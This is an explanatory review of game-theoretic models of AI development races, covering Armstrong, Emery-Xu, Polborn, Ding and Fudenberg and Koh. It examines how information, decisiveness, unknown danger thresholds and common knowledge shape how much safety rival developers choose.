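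An extreme example shows why low enmity matters. With e = 0.01, the developers hardly care who wins, yet at μ = 0.5 the risk is 67% if capabilities are private, compared with 2% if they are public and 0% if they are unknown. In the private case, a developer with capability 0.3 chooses a safety level of about 0.3. It would like to be more careful, but all the scores lie within 0.005 of each other, so a little more care would put it behind every possible rival, including weaker ones that are even less careful. When capabilities are public, a developer with a clear lead knows it can be careful and stay ahead, and its rival has almost no reason to overtake a careful leader.

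Private information is safer than public information when μ is high. If capabilities are private, a catastrophe usually requires a weak winner, which means every developer must be weak. If they are public, it only requires the two strongest developers to be close in capability. As μ grows, the risk therefore shrinks much faster with private capabilities, in proportion to 1/μⁿ rather than 1/μ.

| Developers | Enmity e | μ | Unknown | Private | Public |
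|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

A higher μ lowers the risk whatever the developers know, because they gain less by cutting corners. Lower enmity generally lowers it too. Adding developers raises the risk when capabilities are public, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. It also raises the risk when capabilities are unknown, unless μ is high enough for everyone to be fully safe. When capabilities are private, the effect depends on μ. Going from two developers to five raises the risk from 19% to 44% at μ = 2 but lowers it from 2% to 0.5% at μ = 6, because at least one of the five is likely to be capable enough to win safely.

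Armstrong and colleagues suggested that funders could favour technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage, and that developers could merge or build trust. They also suggested that developers with low capability and low enmity could share more information while others kept it secret, but warned that secrecy might hinder trust. When they published the paper in *AI & Society* in 2016, they added to its summary that if the results persisted in more realistic models, they would be a guide to safer development.

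### The reward for being slightly ahead

This result depends heavily on the unrealistic assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. If two developers are equally capable and know it, either can turn an even chance of winning into a certainty by cutting safety slightly. The other can then do the same, and they continue until no safety is left.

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong written largely in collaboration with Nuño Sempere, describes this as a cliff in the payoffs. An infinitesimal increase in risk buys a finite increase in the chance of winning, and a finite gain always beats an infinitesimal loss. The post then replaces the cliff with a slope, so that a little more effort makes winning only a little more likely. If s₁ is a developer's own chance of building a safe AI and s₂ is its rival's, it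 should move resources from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in s₁) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < 1 − (1 − e)s₂/s₁.

Suppose both developers have an 80% chance of being safe and an even chance of winning, and e = 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.5. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a relative rise of 2%, is worthwhile only if the developer's chance of being safe stays above about 79.2%, a relative fall of less than 1%. If the rival is twice as safe as the developer, the right-hand side is 0 because the developer gets as much from the rival's victory as from its own, so it has no reason to cut safety further.

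A reckless rival changes this calculation even for a developer with no enmity. In one example from the post, a developer could raise its chance of winning to one half by becoming as reckless as its rival, with safety and the chance of winning both changing linearly. The corrected answer, which came from a commenter, is that the developer should cut corners only if its chance of winning is below 25%, and stop when it reaches 25%. The rival's exact level of recklessness doesn't matter, as long as the rival is less safe than the developer was at the start.

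The cliff also explains why ignorance appears so helpful in the 2013 model. A developer that doesn't know how strong its rival is can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, so its expected payoff changes gradually with its level of safety instead of jumping. A reader who had summarised the post for a newsletter concluded that more information probably isn't a problem in practice, since nobody can be sure who will win and a developer that comes second may still earn a lot. Another reader thought the problem was instead a steady incentive to neglect safety, which exists even without a cliff at the finish because developers get money and power at every stage in proportion to what they invest in capabilities.

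### Races with an element of luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose article appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024, kept the rest of the 2013 model for two players but let luck affect the result. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first developer wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The parameter m, decisiveness, sets how much a higher score improves a developer's chance of winning. At m = 0, each developer has a 50% chance, and in the limit of infinite m, the developer with the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model. A lead of 0.1 gives a developer a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. Polborn's exponent α has a similar role, but it applies to the ratio between the developers' strengths, while m applies to the difference between their scores.

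Luck makes the biggest difference when two developers know that they are equally capable. If one of them cuts safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by εm/4. The expected gain is es × εm/4 and the expected loss is ε/2, so both choose s = 2/(me), capped at 1. With e = 0.9, they choose full safety at m = 2, 37% at m = 6 and 11% at m = 20. In the 2013 model they would choose 0%.

Revealing capabilities makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer. In an extremely decisive race, a developer with capability 1 and an enmity of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 53% if it knows only its own capability. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.95, its safety level falls to 6%. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.1, it can be fully safe. The overall effect depends on which kind of race is more common and how sharply developers react.

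As decisiveness (m) falls, the bad effect weakens first. Close rivals are very sensitive to m because a small change in either score can decide their race, so they raise their safety quickly as luck becomes more important. A developer that cannot see its rival's capability expects a larger gap on average and reacts more slowly. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer than private information below m = 6 and more dangerous above it.

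The hazard in this example doesn't keep growing with m. In the limit of large m, the 2013 formulas apply again, and for these values of μ and e they give a risk of 49% whether capabilities are private or public. The hazard therefore appears when the race becomes fairly decisive and fades as luck disappears. With μ = 3, it would persist in the limit, where the risk is 27% if capabilities are public and 13% if they are private. The hazard requires high decisiveness, but its size also depends on how much capability matters.

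The advantage of complete ignorance is more robust. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that developers who don't know even their own capabilities are always at least as safe as developers who know only their own. This result is hard to apply, though, because they regard complete ignorance as a lower limit on what states know. Real states have at least some understanding of how to build a new technology. They also prove that more decisive races are more dangerous when capabilities are unknown or private, unless the risk is zero. For public capabilities, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck. In their simulations, the risk with public capabilities rises steeply with decisiveness (m), then declines slightly above about m = 20.

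### Historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with four cases. Their example of a close race with public information is Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union publicly launched in 1957. The United States had given its own satellite programme low priority, but then sped it up and launched a satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not provoke its rivals into a race.

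In the other two cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss, one side is far ahead. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which are openly far behind the nuclear powers, have mostly accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing. But when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", the United States built missiles quickly instead of giving up. Its air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the build-up.

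These examples show that information about a rival can change how fast a country moves. They are weaker evidence about safety, since in most of them the country responded by spending more or moving faster, without obviously neglecting precautions. The missile race also differs from the model because it involved a false belief. In the model, a state may not know its rival's capability, but it knows the true distribution that capability is drawn from, so it cannot systematically misjudge its rival as the United States did.

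Their example for decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was within reach. The United States then expanded its programme enormously and later tested a bomb, although some of its physicists still worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the idea that clearer prospects make a race more dangerous, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which presumably raised enmity.

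### When the loser's AI is also dangerous

In the model described so far, only the winner can cause a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause one by running dangerous tests during the race. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then γ times the winner's safety plus (1 − γ) times the loser's, where γ lies between 0.5 and 1. Only the winner's safety matters when γ = 1, and both matter equally when γ = 0.5.

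The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share grows, whatever the developers know about capabilities. When capabilities are unknown, equilibrium safety is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). With μ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and a very decisive race, safety falls from 80% at γ = 1 to 44% at γ = 0.5, so the risk rises from 20% to 56%.

This happens because safety has become a public good. Part of a developer's care now protects the prize when its rival wins, and the developer places little value on an enemy's victory. At e = 0, it would value that protection fully and be just as careful as before. When developers know their own capabilities, the average risk also rises because the loser's choices have more weight, and the loser is usually the weaker developer, which tends to take less care.

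In the earlier two-player example, each racer added a separate risk, which gave developers a reason to drop out. Here, both developers must stay in the race, and γ only divides responsibility for safety between them. Whether dangerous losers encourage restraint therefore depends on whether losers create extra danger and whether developers can leave the race.

One developer's carelessness can also make another less careful when the two have different stakes in avoiding a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind a catastrophe less than democracies do. Under this assumption, an autocracy chooses less safety, and a democracy racing against it also chooses less safety than it would against another democracy.

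### Knowing the danger in advance

In both models, developers know how much risk goes with each level of safety, so they are never uncertain about how difficult alignment is. Another strong assumption is that both developers know how decisive the race is, and that each knows the other knows. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that without this assumption, a state might cut corners in a race it considers indecisive simply because it thinks its rival disagrees.

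A small change to the 2013 model shows how a harder alignment problem might affect the race. Suppose that a safety level of s produces a safe AI with probability θs, and that all developers agree on θ. Since a catastrophe is worth 0, θ scales every payoff equally and doesn't affect what developers choose. Two developers with e = 1 and μ = 2 who don't know their capabilities would still choose s = 1, but at θ = 0.5 the risk would be 50% instead of 0%. Being unsure about θ wouldn't change their behaviour either, as long as they couldn't learn more about it during the race.

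Difficulty could instead make shortcuts more dangerous. Suppose the chance of a safe AI is s², so halving safety cuts this chance to a quarter. With e = 1, μ = 1 and unknown capabilities, two developers would choose s = 0.5 in the original model, giving a 50% risk. With s², they would choose s = 1, and the risk would disappear. A harder problem can therefore leave the race just as reckless or make it perfectly safe, depending on how the model represents difficulty. Polborn's model adds an unknown danger threshold, so nobody in it knows in advance which level of recklessness is safe.

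Developers may also learn about the danger as they go. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the 2013 paper, one commenter objected that each laboratory in the model chooses its safety level only once. A real laboratory might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe that their current or upcoming work threatened human survival. The commenter saw this as a reason to doubt that learning about one's own progress makes the race more dangerous. This is a good objection because a developer that discovers it is close to a powerful AI has probably also learnt something about how that AI behaves. As Fudenberg and Koh note, developers that choose only once also cannot watch a rival before choosing, so the model cannot show how hidden progress affects dynamic races.

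### When a safety warning reveals progress

The same announcement may contain news about both danger and capability. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme to help others fix their systems. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a model in which a laboratory chooses whether to reveal what it knows.

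A laboratory knows privately whether its research is advanced, and it may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning proves that the danger is real and lets defenders respond, but it doesn't directly reveal how advanced the laboratory is. Its rival then decides whether to speed up. Proof of danger makes speeding up less attractive, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning is also evidence that the rival may need to catch up. The rival speeds up only if it puts the probability that the laboratory is advanced at or above some threshold u.

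Among laboratories with dangerous findings, let q be the share that are advanced. If q is below a threshold u, warnings don't provoke a race. If q is above u, warnings provoke a race with positive probability, even though nobody doubts them. Advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often, and the rival infers that a laboratory that warns is less likely to be advanced. When the reward for warning is too small to get many advanced laboratories to speak up, the rival speeds up only some of the time.

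Suppose that q = 0.6 and u = 0.5, and that a rival's acceleration lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 4 and a less advanced one's by 1. The cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and issuing one brings a benefit of 2. Ding's formulas imply that advanced laboratories with dangerous findings publish 12% of the time, less advanced ones publish 18% of the time, and the rival speeds up after 20% of warnings. If a subsidy raises the benefit to 4, all three figures double. There are twice as many warnings and each is twice as likely to provoke the rival, so warnings lead to four times as many accelerations. Half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories in both cases, so an observer who looked only at who issued them would not notice that the race had sped up.

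Warnings can still make everyone safer. If a laboratory's only reason to warn is that defenders will make a shared accident less likely, it won't warn when it expects the rival's response to add more risk than the defenders remove. If defenders cut the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points and an acceleration by the rival raises it by 8, the laboratory will warn only if the chance of provoking that acceleration is below five eighths. Subsidies weaken this safeguard because a laboratory might warn for the money. Ding finds that a limited subsidy can reduce accidents, but only if the laboratory has little to lose from an accident. A confidential channel for some reports can make each public warning less likely to provoke a rival.

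The Mythos episode doesn't test these predictions. Anthropic published information about the model's performance along with its warning, so rivals didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from the danger alone. Ding also acknowledges that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

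## How do developers behave when none of them knows where the danger begins?

In Polborn's model, developers don't know where the danger begins, but they all assign the same probabilities to the position of the hidden threshold, and this is common knowledge. The risk they take depends heavily on how much a small advantage improves a developer's chance of winning, and it can be quite independent of how dangerous they think the technology is.

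Polborn's historical example is the Manhattan Project physicists' fear of igniting the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set a limit of about three in a million for the chance of destroying the Earth, and a calculation put the chance slightly below that. Polborn calls that precision a fantasy. In any one simulation the atmosphere either ignites or doesn't, so the uncertainty was about whether the physicists had the right simulation. Weapon designers made this kind of mistake in an early hydrogen bomb test, which had two and a half times the yield they had calculated because they had treated one isotope of lithium as almost inert.

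### The model

Each of N developers chooses a level of recklessness x, from 0 up to some maximum. A higher x means looser restraints on its AI, which make the AI both stronger and more dangerous. A catastrophe follows if the highest x that anyone chooses, m, reaches the hidden threshold. The probability of this is F(m). If there is no catastrophe, developer i wins with a probability that depends on relative strength, and its expected payoff is

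[1 − F(m)] × π × xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + x_N^α) − F(m).

The exponent α measures how decisive the race is. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1. At π = 1, a developer would be indifferent between losing without a catastrophe and taking a gamble with equal chances of victory and catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that gamble, so he regards a π below 1 as a mild assumption.

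It looks less mild when converted to the enmity e from the earlier models. In those models, compared with losing, winning adds e to a developer's payoff and a catastrophe subtracts 1 − e, so π = e/(1 − e). An enmity of 0.5 corresponds to π = 1, and the 0.9 that Emery-Xu and colleagues used in their example corresponds to π = 9.

### Why everyone is equally reckless

A developer that is more restrained than the most reckless one can improve its chance of winning by loosening its restraints a little. This adds no danger, because the danger depends only on the highest x. The developer has the same reason to keep loosening them until it catches up. So in any equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, all developers choose the same x, even if some care much less about winning than others.

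Once the developers are level, none wants to drop back, because that would lower its chance of winning without making anyone safer. One might still want to push ahead, and the developer with the highest π has the most to gain from doing so. If that developer is content to stay level, all the others are too. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and α = 3. Two developers with π = 0.1 can keep the risk of catastrophe down to 7%. If a developer with π = 3 replaces one of them, the remaining cautious developer matches it, since holding back alone would protect nobody, and the lowest risk they can sustain rises to 47%.

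For the same reason, maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium. If everyone else has dropped all restraint, a developer that keeps some only makes itself more likely to lose the race.

### How much danger they accept

To find safer equilibria, Polborn compares the gain and loss from being slightly more reckless than everyone else. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of π = 0.1, with α = 3. If one raises its recklessness x by 1%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 50.75%, which is worth 0.00075. In a catastrophe, it would lose 1 plus the 0.05 it currently expects from the prize. The increase is worthwhile if it adds less than about 0.07 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, given that the current level is safe. At α = 30, the cutoff is about 0.7 points.

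For any number of developers, an equilibrium below maximal recklessness requires

α(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) ≤ xF′(x) / (1 − F(x)),

where π belongs to the developer that values winning most. The right-hand side is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when x rises by 1%. However small π is, a large enough α makes the condition impossible to meet, and then everyone drops all restraint.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, the right-hand side is x/(10 − x). At π = 0.1 and α = 30, two developers can hold back at x = 4.17, where the risk of catastrophe is 42%. Each accepts this risk even though it considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good.

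If both developers become more pessimistic and think the threshold lies between 0 and 5, they reduce their recklessness to x = 2.08, but the risk is still 42%. Polborn's formula for this example gives the same risk however steeply danger rises with recklessness, because only relative strength affects who wins. If danger begins at half the level of recklessness, both developers can halve their recklessness without changing either one's chance of winning.

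This result fails if the technology is so safe that developers choose maximal recklessness anyway. Making it more dangerous then raises the risk until they start to hold back. The risk also depends on whether developers know that some levels are safe. If the threshold lies between 3 and 10, they still choose 4.17, but the risk is only 17%. If it lies between 5 and 10, they can both stop at 5 and run no risk, because even the first step beyond 5 is too dangerous to be worth taking.

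### A third developer

Polborn states in his abstract that additional players reduce recklessness, but his proof requires π to be below 1. The competitive pressure in the condition above is proportional to (N − 1)π/(N(N + π)). When a third developer joins two others, this pressure falls if π is below 1 and rises if π is above 1. The third developer makes a small lead less likely to win the race, but also reduces each developer's expected share of the prize, so each has less to lose in a catastrophe. When the prize is large, the second effect is stronger.

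The table gives the lowest equilibrium risk when α = 3 and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10.

| Prize π | Enmity e | 2 developers | 3 developers | 4 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 47% | 50% | 49% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 55% | 60% | 61% |

Polborn's condition also exaggerates the benefit of extra developers in very decisive races, because it only considers small changes in recklessness. With ten developers, π = 0.1 and α = 30, it gives a risk of 21%. But a developer that then became 10% more reckless would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 66%, while the risk would rise only to 23%. The lowest level of recklessness at which no developer would gain by jumping ahead has a risk of 34%, which is still below the 42% for two developers but much closer to it.

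### Would developers settle on the safest level?

In the two-developer examples, every level of recklessness above that of the safest equilibrium is also an equilibrium. Polborn builds on Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which studies public goods whose supply depends on the smallest individual contribution, as safety does in this model. Hirshleifer argued that players in such games would naturally coordinate on the best equilibrium, since all of them prefer it.

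A complete collapse of restraint seems avoidable in the example with π = 0.1 and α = 3. Suppose that maximal recklessness means a 90% risk. A developer that must choose between that and the 7% level should choose 7% unless it is more than 99% sure that its rival will choose 90%, because winning a race that probably ends in catastrophe is worth very little. Small doubts are harder to deal with, because a developer that expects its rival to accept a 10% risk should accept 10% as well. A false rumour that one developer has loosened its restraints can therefore lead both to loosen them.

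In a footnote, Polborn suggests that if the players moved in turn, only the safest equilibrium would remain. He gives no proof, but the first developer could choose the safest level and expect the second to match it. Sometimes the first developer can do better. At the 7% level, each developer has an expected payoff of −0.02, because the danger outweighs half of a small prize. If the first developer instead commits to almost total restraint, the second can win without being reckless, and the first, though it loses, can expect about 0. This only works if the first developer can't loosen its restraints later.

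Environmental economists have also studied games with an unknown threshold, in which players share a resource that collapses if they use too much of it. Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective risk-taking in the commons*, find that cautious and dangerous equilibria typically coexist when the threshold has two possible values. An earlier version of that work, *Collective Risk-Taking with Threshold Effects* (Lucchetti, 2015), reports a laboratory experiment in which most individual choices fitted the cautious equilibria, but some groups ended up in dangerous ones even when every member was averse to risk. Hirshleifer's optimism therefore seems reasonable as a prediction about most people, but a single reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

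### What developers learn by surviving

Polborn's developers choose once, so they can't learn from experience. In a longer race, each step that ends without a catastrophe rules out some possible positions of the threshold. In *Threatening thresholds*, Diekert (2017) gives the chance of surviving a further step of size d from a safe level s as (1 − F(s + d)) / (1 − F(s)), where F(x) is the probability that the threshold is at or below x. When every position in a range is equally likely, each safe step raises the chance that the next step of the same size causes a catastrophe.

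Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that a constant hazard rate h is equivalent to an exponentially distributed threshold, with F(x) = 1 − exp(−hx). At h = 0.1, each further unit carries a 9.5% risk, no matter how many a developer has already survived. A developer that survives learns that the levels it has reached are safe, but nothing about the next one. In Polborn's one-shot game with two developers, π = 0.1 and α = 30, this distribution gives an equilibrium risk of 51% for any value of h.

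Survival should make developers bolder only if it is evidence that the technology is less dangerous than they feared. Suppose they think alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a hazard of 0.02 per unit, or hard, with a hazard of 0.2. The average hazard starts at 0.11. After ten safe units, the probability that alignment is hard has fallen to 14% and the average hazard to about 0.05.

A developer that advances safely can become more confident that no dangerous threshold exists and still face a higher risk at its next step. Suppose there is an even chance that no threshold exists, and that otherwise it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. A developer that safely reaches 5 should lower its estimate that a threshold exists from 50% to 33%. But the risk of crossing one rises from 5% to 6.7% per unit of further progress, because any threshold must now lie between 5 and 10.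 Two developers who agree on all of this could still talk past each other if one cites the lower probability that a threshold exists and the other cites the higher risk per unit.

Diekert's game examines how learning affects behaviour when players with a common prior share a resource, such as a freshwater reservoir that salt water will ruin if they draw too much. In the cautious equilibrium, they expand their use once or never. Players learn nothing by keeping their use constant, so if expanding isn't worthwhile today, it won't be tomorrow. If it is worthwhile, they expand in a single step, because taking several steps carries the same chance of crossing the threshold and players who discount the future prefer to benefit sooner. After a successful expansion, they don't expand again because they have more to lose.

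Competition makes that single step much larger. In Diekert's example, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.8 and utility is the square root of consumption. A sole owner who knows that 0.3 is safe would expand to 0.39, with a 13% risk of crossing the threshold. Ten competing users would go from 0.3 to 0.92, with an 88% risk. But if they already knew that 0.64 was safe, they would stay there.

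Covering a given distance in small steps is therefore no safer in this kind of model. Diekert finds that repeated small steps can still be worthwhile if the damage grows with how far players overshoot the threshold, or unavoidable if something limits the size of each step. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) studies a resource whose level fluctuates at random. Its user learns more about the tipping point only when the level reaches a new extreme. If AI development worked this way, a developer trailing the leader would take no new risk and provide no new evidence about where the danger begins.

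### When the damage takes time to appear

These lessons all assume that a catastrophe happens as soon as someone crosses the threshold. Liski and Salanié drop this assumption in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026). Their example is the Greenland ice sheet, which might already be melting irreversibly. They use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe.

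Suppose a developer jumps to 5 when the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and a catastrophe, once triggered, appears after an exponentially distributed delay averaging two years. Just after the jump, the legacy (the probability that a catastrophe has already been triggered but has not yet appeared) is 50%. After one year without a catastrophe it is still 38%, so a developer that treats that year as proof of safety is badly overconfident. After five such years it is 8%.

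Liski and Salanié show that two ways of modeling a catastrophe are opposite extremes. If the hazard depends only on the current level, the catastrophe is implicitly already on its way. If the catastrophe happens immediately once an unknown threshold is crossed, every level reached so far is certainly safe. *Racing to Ruin* belongs with the second kind of model, since stopping ends the danger.

A large legacy makes Liski and Salanié's single planner more cautious only if holding back would still reduce the damage. In that case, the planner retreats at first and may resume experimenting once enough time has passed without a catastrophe. Otherwise, a larger legacy leads to more experimentation, because the planner wants to enjoy the benefits while they last. Polborn's payoff fits the second case, since the loss from a catastrophe is 1 however reckless the developers were. Adding delays to his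 model could therefore make developers bolder even when they suspect that they have already gone too far.

### How much depends on the simplifications

In Polborn's original model, a developer that shows restraint gives up only competitive strength. He also considers a version in which x is an expensive investment in the dangerous technology. Developers that care much less about winning may then stay behind the leaders, and a highly decisive race no longer has to end in maximal recklessness, because the cost of investing can hold everyone back. This version seems closer to the race to build larger models, which are expensive to train, while the original fits decisions about how much freedom to give an existing AI. If restraint were expensive, for instance because it required safety research, developers would have a further reason to be reckless.

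The model also uses a single number for an AI's strength and its danger, so a developer can't spend money to make its AI safer at the same strength, or find a safety technique that customers would pay for. Polborn's later model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda separates speed from safety.

The most important omission may be research into where the danger lies. If everyone knew the threshold exactly, stopping just short of it would be a riskless equilibrium at any level of decisiveness, because going further would mean certain catastrophe. Even a crude public test would help. Suppose, in the example with a 42% risk, that one could show whether the threshold lies below or above 5. If it lies below, the developers scale back and the risk remains 42%, but if it lies above, they can stop at 5 and the risk disappears. The average risk falls to 21%, though maximal recklessness remains an equilibrium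 whatever the result.

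## Why is agreement about the danger not enough without common knowledge?

The heads of rival AI companies can agree that a slower pace would be better and still not slow down. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he added that a pause would achieve nothing "unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. In another session, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer the slower pace that Hassabis expected. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei answered that "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down" would be very difficult to get.

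Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and conclude that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. They attribute the statement that a slower pace "would be better for the world" to Amodei, as does the Transformer article they cite, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. The transcripts from the World Economic Forum and from Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute it to Hassabis. More importantly, Amodei's "they" meant America's geopolitical adversaries, not DeepMind. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work it out. His remark therefore fits a game between states better than one between companies, though Fudenberg and Koh note that their model may apply to states too.

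The journalist Robert Wright, whom New Savanna quotes, thought Hassabis's answer was easy to give because nobody expects all the other players to agree to a pause soon. But even if both men were sincere, each would need some confidence that his rivals would pause too.

### How much confidence does restraint require?

In the earlier two-player example with enmity e, the risk of catastrophe is p whether one developer races or both do. How confident a developer must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same depends on what it would gain or lose compared with racing. It gains p − e/2 if the rival also holds back and loses (1 − p)e/2 if the rival races.

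The expected gain and loss are equal when the probability that the rival holds back is at the threshold given earlier:

(1 − p)e / (p(2 − e)).

| Shared risk, with e = 0.5 | Gain from holding back if the rival does | Loss from holding back if the rival races | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.175 | 78% |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 22% |

*Global Games*, Yildiz's lecture for a game theory course at MIT, covers risk dominance, a standard way to compare two equilibria. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the best reply to a rival equally likely to take either action. Here, mutual restraint is risk-dominant when p is above 2e/(2 + e), which is 40% at e = 0.5 and 67% at e = 1. With e = 0.5 and a risk between 25% and 40%, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but a developer with no idea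 what its rival will do should race.

A developer's confidence that its rival won't race depends partly on what it thinks the rival believes. A rival will race if it doesn't know about the danger, or if it knows but thinks the developer doesn't.

### The email game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even a long chain of such knowledge can be very different from common knowledge. In his example, two players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which one they are playing. The version below applies his argument to the payoffs of the AI race.

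Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 10% risk from racing, or hard, with a 30% risk. Only the first developer finds out which. If alignment is hard, the first developer's computer sends a message to the second developer's. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, and each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. The exchange ends when a message is lost, after about 100 messages on average.

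If alignment is easy, the first developer races, because racing is better whatever its rival does. If the second developer receives nothing, it is 99% sure that alignment is easy, so it races too.

Suppose alignment is hard, and the first developer has sent its message but received no confirmation. Either the message or the confirmation got lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. The first developer is therefore just over 50% sure that its rival received nothing and will race. It would need to be 78% sure that its rival will hold back before holding back itself, so it races.

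A second developer that received one message but no reply to its confirmation is just over 50% sure that its confirmation got lost, in which case the first developer will race. So it races too, and the same argument applies after each further message. After fifty messages, both developers know that alignment is hard, each knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels. They still race, although they could both hold back if the danger were common knowledge.

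The result changes if a hard alignment problem means a 60% risk. A developer then needs only 22% confidence to hold back, less than the almost 50% chance that an unanswered message arrived. The first developer can hold back whenever alignment is hard, and the second can hold back after a single message. In this game, a lack of common knowledge therefore prevents restraint only when restraint requires a lot of confidence.

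Real executives are unlikely to reason through fifty steps, or to expect their rivals to. A developer that stops reasoning after a few steps might well hold back after fifty confirmations. The argument is more useful as a warning about how companies communicate. *Faulty Communication* finds that the problem persists when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. A series of meetings that each include only some of the AI companies could therefore fail where one meeting of all of them would succeed.

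A mediator may also help. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose a mediator sends each developer a separate warning when alignment is hard. A developer that receives one knows its rival has probably received one too. At a 30% risk, both can hold back after a warning, without common knowledge or a chain of confirmations, as long as each warning arrives at least 78% of the time.

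### Private estimates of the danger

In practice, each developer would probably have its own estimate of the danger, close but not identical to its rival's. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies games of this kind, in which chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error. It proves that in games with two players and two actions, the players end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors become very small.

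Yildiz illustrates this with two partners who each decide whether to invest. Investing yields θ if the other partner also invests and θ − 1 if not, while not investing yields 0. Investing is therefore better whatever the other does if θ is above 1, and worse whatever the other does if θ is below 0. Between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria if θ is common knowledge. But if each partner sees only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ, both invest when their estimates are above 1/2 and neither invests when they are below it. A partner with an estimate of 0.1 knows that the other's estimate could be lower, and that the other might suspect θ is below 0. Repeating this reasoning rules out investing at higher and higher estimates, starting from 0, and similar reasoning rules out not investing at lower and lower estimates, starting from 1. The two ranges meet at 1/2, because a partner with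 exactly that estimate thinks the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower.

In the AI race with a shared risk, this kind of reasoning spreads only upward from low estimates of the risk. With e = 0.5, a developer that estimates the risk at less than 25% races whatever its rival does. A developer with a slightly higher estimate can't be confident enough that its rival will hold back, so it races too, and the same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates up to 40%. Small private doubts therefore rule out the restraint that common knowledge would allow between 25% and 40%. Above 40%, both may hold back, but both may also race, because at any shared risk below 100%, racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

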